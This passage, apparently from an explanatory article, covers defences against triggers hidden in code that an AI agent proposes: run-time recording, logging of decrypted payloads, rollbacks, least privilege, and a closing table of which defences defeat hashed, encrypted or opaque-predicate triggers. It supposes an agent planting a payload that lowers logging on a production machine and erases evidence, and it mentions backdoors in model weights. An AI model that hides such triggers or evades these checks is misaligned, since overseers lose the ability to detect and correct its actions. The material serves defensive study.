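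The company can also record which parts of a program have run. If the "warning" branch never ran in the sandbox but runs on prod-01 an hour after acceptance, the harness can report it, or stop the program before the branch executes. In 2010 Matthew Hicks and colleagues applied a similar idea to processors with BlueChip, which removed circuits that had stayed unused during testing and let software take over if the processor later needed them. A year later, Cynthia Sturton, Hicks and colleagues showed that an attacker could design malicious circuits that this test did not flag. Stopping new branches can also interrupt legitimate programs when they handle rare errors, because tests tend to miss that code.

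### What the payload reveals when it runs

Encryption protects a payload only until it runs, as Futoransky and colleagues acknowledge, so decryption is a good time to inspect it. PowerShell, a Microsoft language for administering Windows machines, can already log each block of a script after any decoding, just before it runs. A harness could likewise record every text that the configuration tries to run or apply as a setting, along with the key and the inputs that produced it.

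For the encrypted logging trigger, the record would contain "prod-01", the key and the line that sets the level to "warning". If the harness waits for a second check before applying that line, it can stop the payload. If it only writes a record, an investigator learns what happened only after the payload has run. The record must go to a machine that the agent cannot control, because a payload that reduces logging might otherwise erase the evidence that it ran.

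Such records are useful beyond the one incident. Kaneko notes that investigating an attack can supply the labelled examples a defender needs to rebuild a rule installed through poisoned labels.

A backdoor in a model's weights leaves less evidence than an encrypted payload. The model never decrypts anything readable, so the record shows only an input and an unusual answer.

### What a rollback cannot undo

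A rollback restores the previous configuration. The company should rehearse it, because a backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete. The agent should not be able to change the software that performs the rollback. If an agent proposes changes continually and the fifth of twenty was harmful, the fifteen later ones may depend on it, or the agent may have written them after the payload ran. Restoring the configuration from before the fifth change and reviewing the fifteen later ones again is slower but safer than removing only the fifth.

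Rolling back the log level on prod-01 does not recover the details that the program failed to record in the meantime, and a rollback cannot recall a sent email or return stolen money. Removing the malicious code from Copay's app could not make a customer's stolen private key secret again. A payload can send an access token to an outsider in a single message, so after any suspicious run the company has to replace every secret that the program could reach. When an action would be irreversible, a limit set beforehand, such as a maximum payment or a person's approval, is more useful than a fast rollback.

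The table shows how these defences affect each method of hiding a trigger. Restricting or scrambling inputs does not change the outcome of an opaque predicate, but it can affect an environment check that the predicate disguises.

| Defence | Hashed comparison | Encrypted payload | Opaque predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the value | The check never matches | The program cannot make the key | The predicate still works, but a check behind it never matches |
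| Match test and production | The payload also runs in the test, unless the value arrives later | The same, and the test can record the decrypted text | The test takes the same branches as production |
| Scramble inputs | The hash no longer matches | The key comes out wrong | The outcome does not change |
| Rewrite from the purpose | The stored hash disappears | The unreadable block disappears | The odd arithmetic disappears |
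| Least privilege | Blocks forbidden actions only | Blocks forbidden actions only | Blocks forbidden actions only |
| Staged rollout | Helps if many machines match, little if one does | Usually little, since the key needs an exact value | Depends on the check that it disguises |
| Recording at run time | Shows the matching value and the branch | Shows the key and the payload | Shows which branches ran |
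| Rollback | Stops further harm only | Stops further harm only | Stops further harm only |
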